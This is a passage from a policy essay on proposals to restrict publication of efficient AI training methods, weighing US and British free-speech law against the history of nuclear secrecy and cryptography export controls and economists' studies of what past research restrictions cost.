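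If the government had asked a judge to block the transformer paper in 2017, the paper would easily have survived the test of direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Any damage would have been indirect, because other people had to develop the idea and buy a great many chips. It would not have been immediate either, since ChatGPT appeared five years later and nobody has built a superintelligence yet. Only the third condition would have favoured the government, because human extinction is irreparable.

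A future paper might be easier to block if officials could show that its method would let anyone with a few gaming cards train a system that had already proved dangerous, because the harm would be much more imminent. They would need evidence about that particular method, and general warnings about AI would probably not be enough. Mark and Scher found no clear precedent for restraining publication because of a speculative risk, even an existential one. The closest example is a 1979 order that blocked a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case before an appeals court could rule.

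Congress could instead require researchers to submit papers to a licensing office. Courts have accepted some licensing of speech, but only when the standards are clear, decisions are quick, applicants can go before a judge and the government has to justify any refusal. Article VIII lacks criteria, deadlines and appeals, so Congress would have to add them. Quick decisions would be difficult if American and Chinese officials had to agree on each paper.

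Withdrawing public money would be easier than banning publication, because a government agency that declines to fund work on efficient training does not forbid anyone to publish it. The loss of funding would greatly affect universities but have almost no effect on companies that pay for their own research.

Papers also come with code, and sometimes with a trained model's weights. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the algorithms, which people write for one another to read and discuss, but not the weights, which are instructions to a machine. Civil-liberties groups disagree. EFF holds that code is speech and opposes export controls on language models. In a comment quoted by Lawfare, a group led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla warns that courts may find that limits on publishing weights "implicate the First Amendment".

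Federal appeals courts disagree about when code counts as protected speech. In the 1990s one sided with Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish an encryption program, but the ruling never became binding. In February 2026 another ruled on computer files for 3D-printing guns in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026). The court accepted that code can be protected speech, but found that Defense Distributed had not shown that its own code was expressive enough (Bloomberg Law, *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation*, 2026). In August the company asked the Supreme Court to decide whether code that communicates something needs any further sign of expressiveness to be protected (Defense Distributed, 2026). If it does, a government might be unable to suppress a machine-learning paper but able to suppress the program that lets other people use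 the method immediately.

### How British law differs

British judges could more easily uphold a ban. They apply Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which allows a government to limit expression when necessary in a democratic society for purposes such as national security and public safety. The European Court of Human Rights examines prior restraints with special care but does not presume them unlawful.

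In 1991 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on injunctions that had kept British newspapers from reporting the memoirs of Peter Wright, a former officer of the security service MI5. It accepted the injunctions for the period before his book *Spycatcher* went on sale in the United States in July 1987, but rejected them for the period afterwards, when anyone could import a copy. By the same reasoning, Britain could more easily justify suppressing a new training method than one that a foreign laboratory had already put online.

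The Export Control Act 2002 gives British scientists some extra protection. Ministers may not use export controls to regulate communication in the ordinary course of scientific research unless the interference is necessary, and no greater than necessary. But Parliament could remove that protection with a new Act. A British court could declare the new Act incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights but, unlike an American court, could not strike it down.

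### What science would lose, and how supporters reply

Secret research gets less checking. On 16 November 2026 Anthropic privately gave several outside cryptographers its results on lattice cryptography, a family of methods designed to resist quantum computers. One result was a new quantum attack. Two weeks later, the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reported that the attack would take vastly more computation against current US standards than the best earlier attacks. The group still expected the attack to improve soon and recommended using the highest security level each application could support.

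Some results are easy to check. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that if an attack runs in a few hours, its discoverer can send people the code. A claimed speed-up is harder to check, because even when a computer has verified the proof, experts have to make sure that the theorem means what its authors think it means. Efficient training methods are also hard to check, because other groups must train models with and without the method to see whether it helps. When Google researchers retested many published changes to the transformer in 2021, most brought no meaningful improvement.

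Supporters of a ban needn't regret that loss, because false leads waste the time of people they want to slow down. But they should care about mistakes that reach regulators. An official who believes a false claim of a tenfold saving might cut the chip limit to a few gaming cards for no reason. The lattice review suggests that confidential review could be a partial remedy. Its reviewers did useful work in two weeks, but Anthropic then published its results, so anyone could check the reviewers as well. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts delays in disclosing dangerous findings but not a slowdown in the research itself. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, adds that limits on the search for flaws could leave the public more exposed to attack.

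Academic safety research would suffer too, because it overlaps with work on making AI more useful, as Belrose argues. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train a system on people's judgements of which behaviour they preferred. They meant it partly as a safety technique, and five years later it helped turn a text predictor into ChatGPT. A careful official might well have banned the method, which would have left university researchers unable to study the most widely used way of controlling language models.

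Supporters can answer that officials could place such work in the controlled category, and that safety researchers would have decades to catch up. They can also say that commercial secrecy already keeps safety findings from universities. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind scientists told the Financial Times the company had held back research that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models or showed its own models performing worse. A ban could help if it required companies to share those findings, but under MIRI's draft only officials would receive controlled research.

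A ban would affect students most personally. A doctoral student whose topic was banned in her fourth year would have no publishable thesis and nothing to show an employer, and her supervisor could not lawfully help her finish. Foreign students might fare worse. One of Reuters' sources said that some non-American cryptographers could be forbidden to read their own work once it was classified.

Scher and colleagues reply that governments can pay people to change direction. They cite a centre founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists employed on peaceful projects. Machine-learning students have better alternatives than those scientists did, since they could move to the specific applications that the draft encourages. But the draft does not promise any money, and a grant for a new project would not give back the four years.

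A publication ban would favour companies that already have good methods. A start-up can compete with Google today partly because its engineers learned how the transformer works from a free paper. If publication stopped, Google's staff could keep learning from one another, while a newcomer would have only the papers published before the ban. The problem would be worst if the law restricted publication but not private research.

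MIRI's wider ban would reduce that advantage. A company could not use a secret method in any training run above 10²² FLOP unless officials had put it on the whitelist, and they could hardly approve a method for everyone without revealing it. The leading companies would still own the strongest existing models, and the ban would keep out rivals because newcomers could no longer lawfully match those models. Supporters might accept this in order to stop the race, and governments could tax the companies' profits or regulate their prices.

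## Nuclear secrecy, cryptography controls and academic research

The United States has twice tried in peacetime to control what scientists may publish about a whole subject. Nuclear physicists have worked under a secrecy law since 1946. Cryptographers, who design and break codes, faced export rules and government review of their papers from the 1970s until about 2000. The nuclear law is still in force, while most of the controls on cryptography collapsed, so both sides of the argument about AI can cite a precedent.

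### How physicists began to censor themselves

In December 1938, the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann showed that neutrons could split uranium nuclei. Within months, physicists knew that each split released two or three neutrons, which might split further nuclei and set off an enormous explosion. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee at Columbia University, began asking colleagues in February 1939 to stop publishing on the subject because he feared that Nazi Germany would use their results. Most American and British physicists were receptive, according to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, but Szilard could not reach an agreement with Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris, and the plan failed that year.

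The American government had little interest in censoring fission research. An admiral who sat in on a committee meeting in April 1940 suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary. In June the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee that reviewed papers on nuclear fission before journals printed them. It sent the sensitive ones to a few researchers and arranged for journals to publish them later under their original dates, so the authors kept credit for being first. The discoverers of plutonium submitted a paper in January 1941 that was not published until 1946.

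One withheld paper may have affected the war. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. American physicists found that graphite would work well and kept the result secret. German physicists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Quist thinks the German programme might have gone quite differently if they had read the American paper. This is uncertain, though, because another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, realised that impurities in the graphite could explain the bad result, and the army still preferred heavy water.

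Withholding research also revealed information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge that the Soviet Union build one too.

### Knowledge that is secret from birth

The first draft of the Atomic Energy Act, which Senator Brien McMahon introduced in December 1945, would have left basic nuclear science free and restricted only related technical information. Legislators found it too hard to separate the two. Early in 1946 they also learned that Soviet spies had been collecting atomic secrets in Canada and the United States. In April, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein's *Liminal 1946* (Restricted Data, 2013), a Senate committee added a "draconian" secrecy provision. The Act became law on 1 August.

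The Act created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, on producing the uranium or plutonium for them, and on using those materials to generate power. Wellerstein describes this definition as extremely far-reaching, according to Physics World's account of his book on nuclear secrecy. Ordinary government information becomes secret when an official classifies it, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, unless officials release it, so lawyers call it "born classified" or "born secret". The rule applies even to private citizens who have never seen a government document. A physicist without a security clearance could make a discovery at home and then not be allowed to possess her own notes.

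Congress had an alternative in a March 1946 proposal from a State Department committee, under which an international authority would control uranium and the plants that process it. Restricted Data describes this approach as explicitly not about secrecy. It would have worked rather like today's Non-Proliferation Treaty, except that no country could have kept nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on a version of it. MIRI's draft treaty would combine physical control with limits on research.

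A born-secret rule for AI might cover "all data concerning more efficient training of general-purpose AI". Officials would not have to announce in advance which ideas they considered dangerous, but a student who found a way to save 30% of the compute would have to work out for herself whether she had created a state secret. The US government has reduced this problem for nuclear information. Since 1998 the energy secretary or deputy secretary has had to decide personally, and in writing, before the department treats privately generated information as Restricted Data. The first such decision, in 2001, concerned a method of separating uranium with lasers.

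### What secrecy did to physics, reactors and fusion

Officials rarely had to go to court to restrict private nuclear research and publishing. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed the printing plates and 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s the commission asked four companies to stop private research on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it, and all four complied. Quist knows of only one case in which the government sued a private party that refused, so an estimate based on court cases would miss nearly all of the law's burden.

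The centrifuge is the closest thing in nuclear history to a more efficient AI training method. It enriches uranium with roughly a fiftieth of the electricity that the older American plants used, in a building that is much easier to hide. Stopping the four American companies lost them a business but did not keep the technology secret for long. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in 1970 to build centrifuges together, and in 1975 A. Q. Khan took Dutch designs home to Pakistan, which used them for its bomb. Secrecy may still have slowed Khan, since he had to steal designs that he might otherwise have found in published sources.

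Secrecy held back civilian reactors for about eight years. Before 1954 private companies could generally see Restricted Data only for defence work, although the commission began letting them join study groups in 1951. President Eisenhower then offered to share peaceful nuclear technology with other countries, and American companies wanted to build power stations. The 1946 law had allowed officials to release information only if this would not "adversely affect" national security. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 relaxed the test to "undue risk", and from 1955 businesses could apply for permits to see data on civilian uses. Congress thereby accepted that some countries might use American help with reactors to make weapons. The first large American power reactor opened in 1957. A shortage of enriched uranium and the priority given to the navy's submarines had also delayed it.

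Britain had sent scientists to help build the American bomb, but the 1946 Act cut off British access to work they had contributed to. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952. The Soviet Union, which the secrecy was mainly meant to hold back, had tested one in 1949 with the help of spies inside the American project.

Fusion research gives a better idea of what happens when outsiders can't check a result. For much of the 1950s, American, British and Soviet physicists worked separately and in secret on ways to hold hot gas in a magnetic field. When the three governments released most of this work in 1958, the physicists found that they had duplicated a good deal of it. Openness clearly helped in 1969, when Western physicists doubted the temperatures that a Soviet group reported for its machine, the tokamak. A British team took a laser to Moscow, measured the temperatures and found that the Soviet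 figures were right. By 1970 Princeton had rebuilt its main fusion machine as a tokamak. The old secrecy rules would have prevented the British visit. However, decades of open research have not produced a commercial fusion power station, so secrecy can't be the main reason fusion is late. Governments kept much of the research on fusion with lasers secret until 1993, because compressing a fuel pellet has a lot in common with setting off a hydrogen bomb.

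University physics as a whole did well. The Atomic Energy Commission paid for large particle accelerators and let the people who used them publish, and by the late 1960s American universities were awarding several times as many physics doctorates a year as before the war. This is good evidence for supporters of a ban that a very broad secrecy law on one application need not ruin the science around it. This success depended on generous public money and on officials who chose to release a great deal. The law also affected people who had no secrets. In 1949 Congress ordered the FBI to investigate every student with a fellowship from the commission, including those whose research was open.

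Withholding information can also be dangerous. During World War II, the army told workers on the atomic bomb only what they needed to know for their own jobs. Quist reports that this delayed the project at least once and allegedly almost caused an accidental chain reaction at a uranium plant in Oak Ridge.

### The hydrogen bomb article

Early in 1979 *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland called "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". Morland, who had no security clearance, had worked out the bomb's design from public sources and conversations. He wanted to show that secrecy about the bomb was an illusion. The government invoked the born-secret rule and asked a federal court to block publication.

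Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order on 9 March and an injunction later that month. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, 1979), he accepted that nobody "builds a hydrogen bomb in the basement" and that a country would need advanced industry and a group of very good scientists. But he thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid unproductive lines of research. He gave the example of the French physicists of the late 1930s, who left an elementary step out of their chain-reaction equation. Nobody noticed the error for about a year.

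He then compared two possible mistakes. If he wrongly silenced the magazine, he would seriously damage press freedom, but a later court could put that right. If he wrongly let it publish, he might help cause a nuclear war that killed everyone. Warren called this a "disparity of risk". Yudkowsky and Soares make nearly the same argument about chip limits, and Warren's version shares its weakness, since it would justify suppressing almost any paper that might conceivably help somebody build a bomb. Warren limited the argument by requiring evidence about this particular article. He had affidavits from the secretaries of state and defence and from Bethe, who said that the article described essential parts of the design that were not in the public literature.

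Warren offered the two sides a panel of mediators, but the magazine wouldn't negotiate over what it could print. Over the next few months, other people worked out or found much of the same material. On 16 September a newspaper in Madison printed a long letter about the design from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, and the government dropped its case the next day. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc* records that *The Progressive* ran Morland's article in November. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* raises the possibility that the government itself leaked the secret by trying to suppress the article, since anyone can infer from a lawsuit that the author got something right.

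The injunction therefore delayed publication by about six months. Publication doesn't seem to have done much harm, because the next country to claim a hydrogen bomb test was India in 1998, and many experts doubt that claim. A reader who wanted to build a bomb would still have needed plutonium or enriched uranium.

### The 1977 letter and voluntary review

Cryptography had no scarce material like plutonium that governments could restrict. For most of the 20th century, they controlled the subject by employing nearly everyone who was good at it. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people who had never met to agree on a secret key over an open line. They had used no classified material, but the NSA regarded the technique as classified, according to an internal history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014). British government cryptographers had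 discovered the main ideas a few years earlier and kept them secret until 1997, but academics in California and Massachusetts rediscovered them independently.

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which had published Hellman's work and was about to hold a conference on it. Meyer warned that the institute and its authors might be breaking the laws on arms exports. He gave only his home address, but reporters found out that he worked for the NSA. The agency's director denied having anything to do with the letter, and a Senate committee agreed that Meyer had acted on his own.

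Stanford's lawyer told Hellman that he could probably publish legally. Hellman later recalled the lawyer saying that, if he lost, the university couldn't pay his fine or go to jail for him. The lawyer advised two of Hellman's students, Ralph Merkle and Stephen Pohlig, against presenting their own papers, because a long court case would hurt a student more than a tenured professor. After talking to their families, they stood on stage while Hellman presented for them. Nobody was prosecuted, but one private individual's letter had kept two students from giving their own talks. Hellman had earlier tried to prevent trouble by asking NSA staff which topics to avoid, but they wouldn't tell him.

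The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, first sought a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, but Congress and the Carter administration did not want one. The agency also reviewed applications to the National Science Foundation, the main public funder of university science, but it was bad at predicting which research would matter. It approved the grant that Ronald Rivest used in developing RSA, the encryption system that later protected most internet traffic, because his proposal was so general that reviewers "did not spot the threat". When *Scientific American* described RSA in 1977, 7,000 people requested the technical report. In the same period, the Patent Office imposed secrecy orders on two encryption inventions and withdrew them after protests.

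Inman then tried persuasion. A group of academics and the NSA's chief lawyer rejected compulsory review and proposed a voluntary scheme. Authors would send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. If they disagreed with the NSA's objections, they could go to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA and three by the president's science adviser. They could also ignore the process. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that by 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and raised security concerns about only two, both of which it settled with the authors.

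That is a light burden, and it's the best evidence that scientific review can work without much harm. But the field was tiny, with a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and fewer than 100 papers a year by Wallerstein's count. NeurIPS alone received more than 21,000 submissions in 2025. If reviewers objected to the same share of NeurIPS papers as the NSA did of cryptography papers, about 4%, they would have to negotiate over some 900. The NSA also had experts who understood the papers, while many of the people best able to judge an AI paper work for the companies an AI agency would regulate.

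Even in cryptography, the NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through. The scheme lasted about a decade. Inman said it fell apart because uses of cryptography had exploded.

### Encryption as a weapon

Throughout this period, American law classed encryption as a munition, alongside missiles and tanks, so exporters needed a licence from the State Department. This hardly mattered while the main buyers were governments, but in the 1990s banks, shops and ordinary people began to need encryption on the internet.

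Daniel Bernstein was a doctoral student at Berkeley when he wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. He asked the State Department whether he could publish it. The department replied that he needed a licence for the program, for a set of instructions in English and for the academic paper that explained the method. It did not say the paper was exempt until June 1995, after Bernstein had sued.

In 1996 President Clinton moved export controls on non-military encryption to the Commerce Department, whose rules were milder but still required a licence to export encryption programs on a floppy disk, though not to export the same text in a printed book. Posting a program on the internet counted as exporting it. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put some short encryption programs on his course website. Officials told him he could export a chapter of his textbook on paper but would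 need a licence for an electronic copy if it contained the controlled programs.

In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled two to one for Bernstein, holding that the rules gave officials unlimited discretion over scientific expression. The Commerce Department had 90 days to decide on a licence or refer the application to the president, who had no deadline, and nobody could appeal to a court. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before more judges and withdrew the panel's opinion (*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, 1999).

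The rehearing never took place, because the government changed the rules in January 2000. Publishers could now post encryption programs freely online if they told the government where, and companies could sell most consumer products abroad after a single technical review. Three months later, the Sixth Circuit ruled in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The court added that national security could outweigh that protection, and sent the case back to a lower court to consider the new rules. Bernstein kept fighting what remained of the old rules. In 2002 a government lawyer assured the judge that officials did not want an email every time researchers at a conference changed an algorithm. According to Brausch's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2016), she ruled against Bernstein in July 2003 because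 he lacked standing to sue.

Bernstein's lawsuit put pressure on the government to relax its encryption controls, but pressure from companies that were losing foreign customers probably mattered at least as much. The courts never finally decided whether the government may license the publication of software, though people often credit these cases with freeing encryption.

Inman later told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreigners adopted the new methods much more slowly than he had feared, so the NSA lost less intelligence than it expected. Asked whether he would act the same way again, he said he would now be more interested in how quickly researchers could provide systems to protect American secrets, and he cited the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter.

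### Weakened ciphers that outlived the rules

The most measurable harm came from a compromise in the 1990s, when the government let American companies export encryption if they made it weak enough for the NSA to break. A typical export product used a 40-bit secret key, which has about a trillion (2⁴⁰) possible values. A computer that tries a billion keys a second can try them all in 18 minutes. The same computer would need about 10²² years to try every possible 128-bit key, the kind Americans could use within the United States.

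Web browsers and servers had to work for both kinds of customer, so the designers of the early web security protocols included strong and weak ciphers and let the two computers select one at the start of each connection. After 2000 nobody needed the weak ciphers, but many operators left them on because they seemed harmless and some old browser might still rely on them.

In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. It works in four steps:

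1. A browser asks a website for a connection with normal RSA encryption, and an attacker between them changes the request to ask for the export version.
2. The server answers with a weak 512-bit key.
3. Because of a bug, the browser accepts the weak key although it never asked for one.
4. The attacker breaks the key, which cost about $100 in rented computing, and can then read or change what passes between the two.

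Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the whole internet for servers that still accepted these keys. On the day of the announcement, 36.7% of secure web servers with browser-trusted certificates accepted them, as did 26.3% of all secure web servers. A week later, the sites still at risk included those of the US Senate and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Safari, Internet Explorer and Chrome for Android were among the browsers with the bug.

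In May 2015 Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues described a second attack, Logjam, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*. It used export versions of Diffie-Hellman key exchange and initially threatened 8.4% of the million most popular websites. In March 2016 a third attack, DROWN, left 33% of HTTPS servers vulnerable through a protocol from 1995. Adrian (2016) reports in *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* that the share of trusted servers accepting export RSA keys had by then dropped to 1.8%. He argues that FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted its rules before engineers designed the protocols.

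These figures count servers that an attacker could have exploited. Nobody knows how many people lost money or secrets this way, and the number may be small. Even so, a policy meant to weaken foreigners' encryption left the Senate's website at risk 15 years after the government dropped it.

A ban on training large AI models wouldn't require anyone to weaken encryption. The nearest equivalent to that would be locks built into chips, such as the licences and operation limits that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose. If chips stopped working without a valid licence, anyone who stole the licensing keys could disable them in every hospital and laboratory that used them. Manufacturers would also have to keep the locks secure for as long as the chips stayed in service, possibly long after a ban had ended.

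### Fundamental research and foreign colleagues

University scientists in the United States have some protection from rules like these. In 1982 a panel of the National Academies studied whether open research was helping the Soviet military, and it recommended limits on using contract clauses to control scientific information, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). In September 1985 President Reagan largely accepted the panel's approach in National Security Decision Directive 189. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, which excludes industrial development and work that companies keep to themselves. Under the directive, fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and if national security requires control, the government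 should impose it only by classifying the work.

Under the directive, a project is either classified or unrestricted, with no middle category of "controlled" work. Article VIII of MIRI's draft lacks a rule this clear. Later administrations have kept the policy, but it covers only federally funded research and makes an exception for restrictions in an Act of Congress. The born-secret rule already falls under that exception, and a law to carry out an AI treaty would too.

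Export law creates a further problem for universities because it also applies inside the United States. Under the deemed-export rule, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national there counts as exporting it to that person's country. A conversation or a look at a screen can be enough. The main exceptions are for permanent residents and refugees. A professor in Texas might therefore need a licence to explain controlled technology to a Chinese student in her own laboratory, but not to an American student.

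Most academics never notice the rule, because it exempts published information, ordinary teaching and fundamental research. The Ninth Circuit noted that encryption software did not get those exemptions in the 1990s. An AI prohibition could remove the exemption for fundamental research, which applies only if researchers are free to publish their work. If the law forbade them to publish a training method, and officials also put the method on the export list, foreign members of a research group would need licences to go on working with their colleagues. More than half of computer science doctorates at American universities go to people on temporary visas. Congress could prevent the licence requirement by writing a separate exemption for university staff and students.

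### Which precedent fits AI better

The two cases differ from each other, and from AI, in ways that affect how well controls can work.

| | Nuclear weapons | Cryptography | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the knowledge | A few academics in 1939, then mainly governments | Governments until 1976, then universities too | Mostly companies, though millions of people know the basics |
| Scarce material | Enriched uranium or plutonium | None | Advanced chips, but fewer of them each year for the same result |
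| Size of the field | Small enough in 1940 for one committee to review its papers | A few dozen American academics around 1980 | About 70,000 people at the leading conferences |
| Commercial demand | None for bombs, some for reactors | Little in the 1970s, very large by the late 1990s | Very large already |

The nuclear precedent is the better guide for a cap on chips, because someone with a stolen paper and no chips is much like one of Morland's readers without plutonium. But physics limits how little material a bomb can use, and that limit doesn't change much. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one weapon. AI training, by contrast, is estimated to become three times more efficient each year. If bomb design had improved at that rate, about 100 grams would have been enough after five years, too little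 for inspectors to track.

Cryptography is a better guide than nuclear secrecy to what would happen if governments tried to control AI papers and software. AI knowledge is already outside government, researchers are used to publishing, and large companies want the results. Controls on cryptography gave way under the same conditions, in a much smaller field. But those controls were never backed by limits on a scarce material, and they applied only to Americans. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Neither precedent shows how well controls would work if China joined them.

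Both comparisons fail more basically because the American government wanted to lead in nuclear physics and cryptography, not to stop them. It kept building bombs and codes in secret while it restrained everyone else. A physicist whose subject became secret in 1946 could apply for a clearance and carry on at Los Alamos. When the NSA objected to a grant proposal by Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of RSA, it offered to fund him itself. Under MIRI's draft, a researcher whose work was banned would have nowhere to continue it, so the personal loss would be greater. There would also be no secret laboratory making progress for spies to steal, as Soviet agents stole from Los Alamos, although officials' files describing the banned methods would be worth stealing.

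This history only partly supports opponents who expect an AI ban to keep expanding. Nuclear and cryptography controls both began very broad, largely because nobody could define narrower ones, and both were loosened once companies wanted to sell reactors or encryption. Officials were willing to relax them because they thought the remaining danger was tolerable. Under an AI ban, companies would press for looser limits from the first day, but better training methods would give officials a reason to tighten them.

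## Studies that measured what research restrictions cost

The history of nuclear secrecy and cryptography controls doesn't show how much research would have happened without them. For other restrictions, economists have tried to estimate this by comparing the affected scientists with similar, unrestricted ones. Suppose output in a restricted field falls by 10% while output in a similar, unrestricted field grows by 20%. If the two would otherwise have grown at the same rate, the restricted field produced 90 ÷ 120, or 75%, of what it would have produced without the restriction. That is a loss of 25%, whereas a simple before-and-after comparison would put it at 10%.

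A measured loss of research after a restriction can combine three effects. Researchers do less of the restricted work, which is what the government intended. Some also give up lawful work close to it, which is a collateral loss. Others move the work abroad, so the loss in one country overstates the loss worldwide.

### Less work on the restricted subject

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still study new lines with private or state money. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, counted later papers that cited 16 of the field's core papers. They used RNA interference, a method of switching off genes, as a comparison. Both fields date from 1998 breakthroughs in the United States, but RNA interference faced no new restriction.

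American stem-cell research fell 35–40% short of the expected level. The shortfall was about 59% in 2002 and 2003 and 29% from 2004 to 2007. By 2007, the difference from other countries was no longer statistically significant.

American output dropped by half in 2001, too early for a policy announced that August to explain much of the drop. Furman and colleagues accept that uncertainty after the 2000 election may have discouraged researchers more than the policy itself. Their method also compares American work with foreign work, so it can't distinguish an American decline from unusually fast growth elsewhere.

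Restrictions can also make permitted work more expensive. After anthrax letters killed five people in 2001, Congress required laboratories to register if they kept certain dangerous pathogens, and the government began to vet everyone with access to them. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, describes a study by Dias and colleagues of what research money bought before and after 2002, using *Klebsiella*, a bacterium the rules did not cover, as the comparison.

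| Subject | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million afterwards | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella* | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

Assuming the cost per paper would otherwise have risen at the same rate as for *Klebsiella*, some other factor made anthrax papers 3.7 times as expensive and Ebola papers 1.5 times as expensive. Morse, who co-chaired the committee behind the original 1990s rules, doubts that regulation explains all of this extra cost. The study didn't account for changes in the kind of research, such as more animal experiments in high-security laboratories. Funding had also surged, and the number of papers rose even as each one cost more.

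In surveys from 2004 and 2005, about 40% of researchers working with the listed pathogens said they had spent research money on security upgrades. Yet in a later survey, 93% agreed that the government should regulate these pathogens. Many also worried that an accidental violation could damage their careers.

### Lawful work that stopped too

In October 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. The pause stopped 21 projects, but officials later let ten of them continue. Some MERS researchers had been adapting the virus to infect mice so that they could test vaccines and drugs. Twenty-one projects are too few to estimate reliably how often such a pause stops research that officials would allow on reflection, and there was no comparison group. Officials replaced the pause with case-by-case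 review in December 2017.

President Trump ordered a broader suspension in May 2025 and gave officials 120 days to write the new policy that would end it. By July the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American academic medical research, had suspended dozens of projects, including tuberculosis studies that critics thought posed little or no risk. The 120 days passed without a new policy.

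The pathogen rules of 2002 seem to have discouraged some work that they didn't cover. Dias and colleagues found that Americans wrote fewer anthrax papers with foreign scientists, but only in research that did not require live, virulent bacteria. Joint work on Ebola grew. The American share of research on adult and animal stem cells slipped from 2003 onward, although Bush's policy did not restrict this research and scientists could easily have switched to it. That is weak evidence of collateral loss, because the American share of RNA interference research also declined later in the period.

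Companies may abandon a whole field after the government restricts a few of their inventions. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered that more than 11,000 patent applications, about one in 25, be kept secret. Inventors who disclosed their work faced up to two years in prison. The government lifted nearly all the orders on 30 November 1945, so an invention from 1940 could stay secret for years longer than one from 1945. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) used this difference to study the effect of long secrecy, comparing secret patents with others of the same type and year.

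Among companies without war-research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited by later patents than those filed in 1940. The gap appeared in citations from inventions made three or four years after the original and then faded, which suggests that the country lost one generation of follow-on work to long secrecy. Gross found no such effect for companies with war contracts.

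The effect on companies' choice of field lasted longer. Suppose two companies had no war contracts, and the government made all of one's wartime patents in a field secret but hardly any of the other's. Allowing for their pre-war records, the estimates imply the first was about 40 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in the late 1940s. The gap was still about 25 points in the late 1950s, long after most of the secrecy orders had ended.

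Patent records can't show whether these companies stopped inventing or only stopped applying for patents. The total loss may also have been small, since the fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly after the war. Secrecy did achieve its purpose, because new technical words from the titles of secret patents did not become more common in other patents and in books until 1945.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 continued the power in peacetime but limited each order to a year unless officials renewed it and gave inventors a right of appeal, which Article VIII of MIRI's draft does not. Between 2005 and 2015, officials issued 1,171 orders on 5.8 million applications, or about one in 5,000. They could apply the Act to a new AI training method today, but only if somebody sought a patent on the method.

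Fear of investigation can reduce research even where no subject is off limits. The US Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from November 2018 to February 2022 according to Technology Times, was meant to counter economic espionage, but critics said it singled out ethnically Chinese scientists and often concerned paperwork about foreign links. *Science Without Borders?* (Ganguli and MacGarvie, 2025) reports an estimate by Flynn and colleagues that the initiative reduced the output of ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States by 8–11% relative to other researchers there. A 2024 version of the Flynn study put the fall at 2–6%, so the result is sensitive to method. Hardly any of these researchers faced charges, so nearly all of the loss was collateral.

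*The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science*, by Jia, Roberts and colleagues, examined the publications of more than 113,000 scientists. Those who had worked with colleagues in China became less productive than those who had worked with colleagues in other foreign countries, especially when measured by citations. Stanford SCCEI's *What Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science?* reports that in the fields NIH investigations affected most, the United States and China both published less than the rest of the world in 2019 and 2020. The pandemic and China's drive for scientific self-reliance came at about the same time, which complicates all these estimates.

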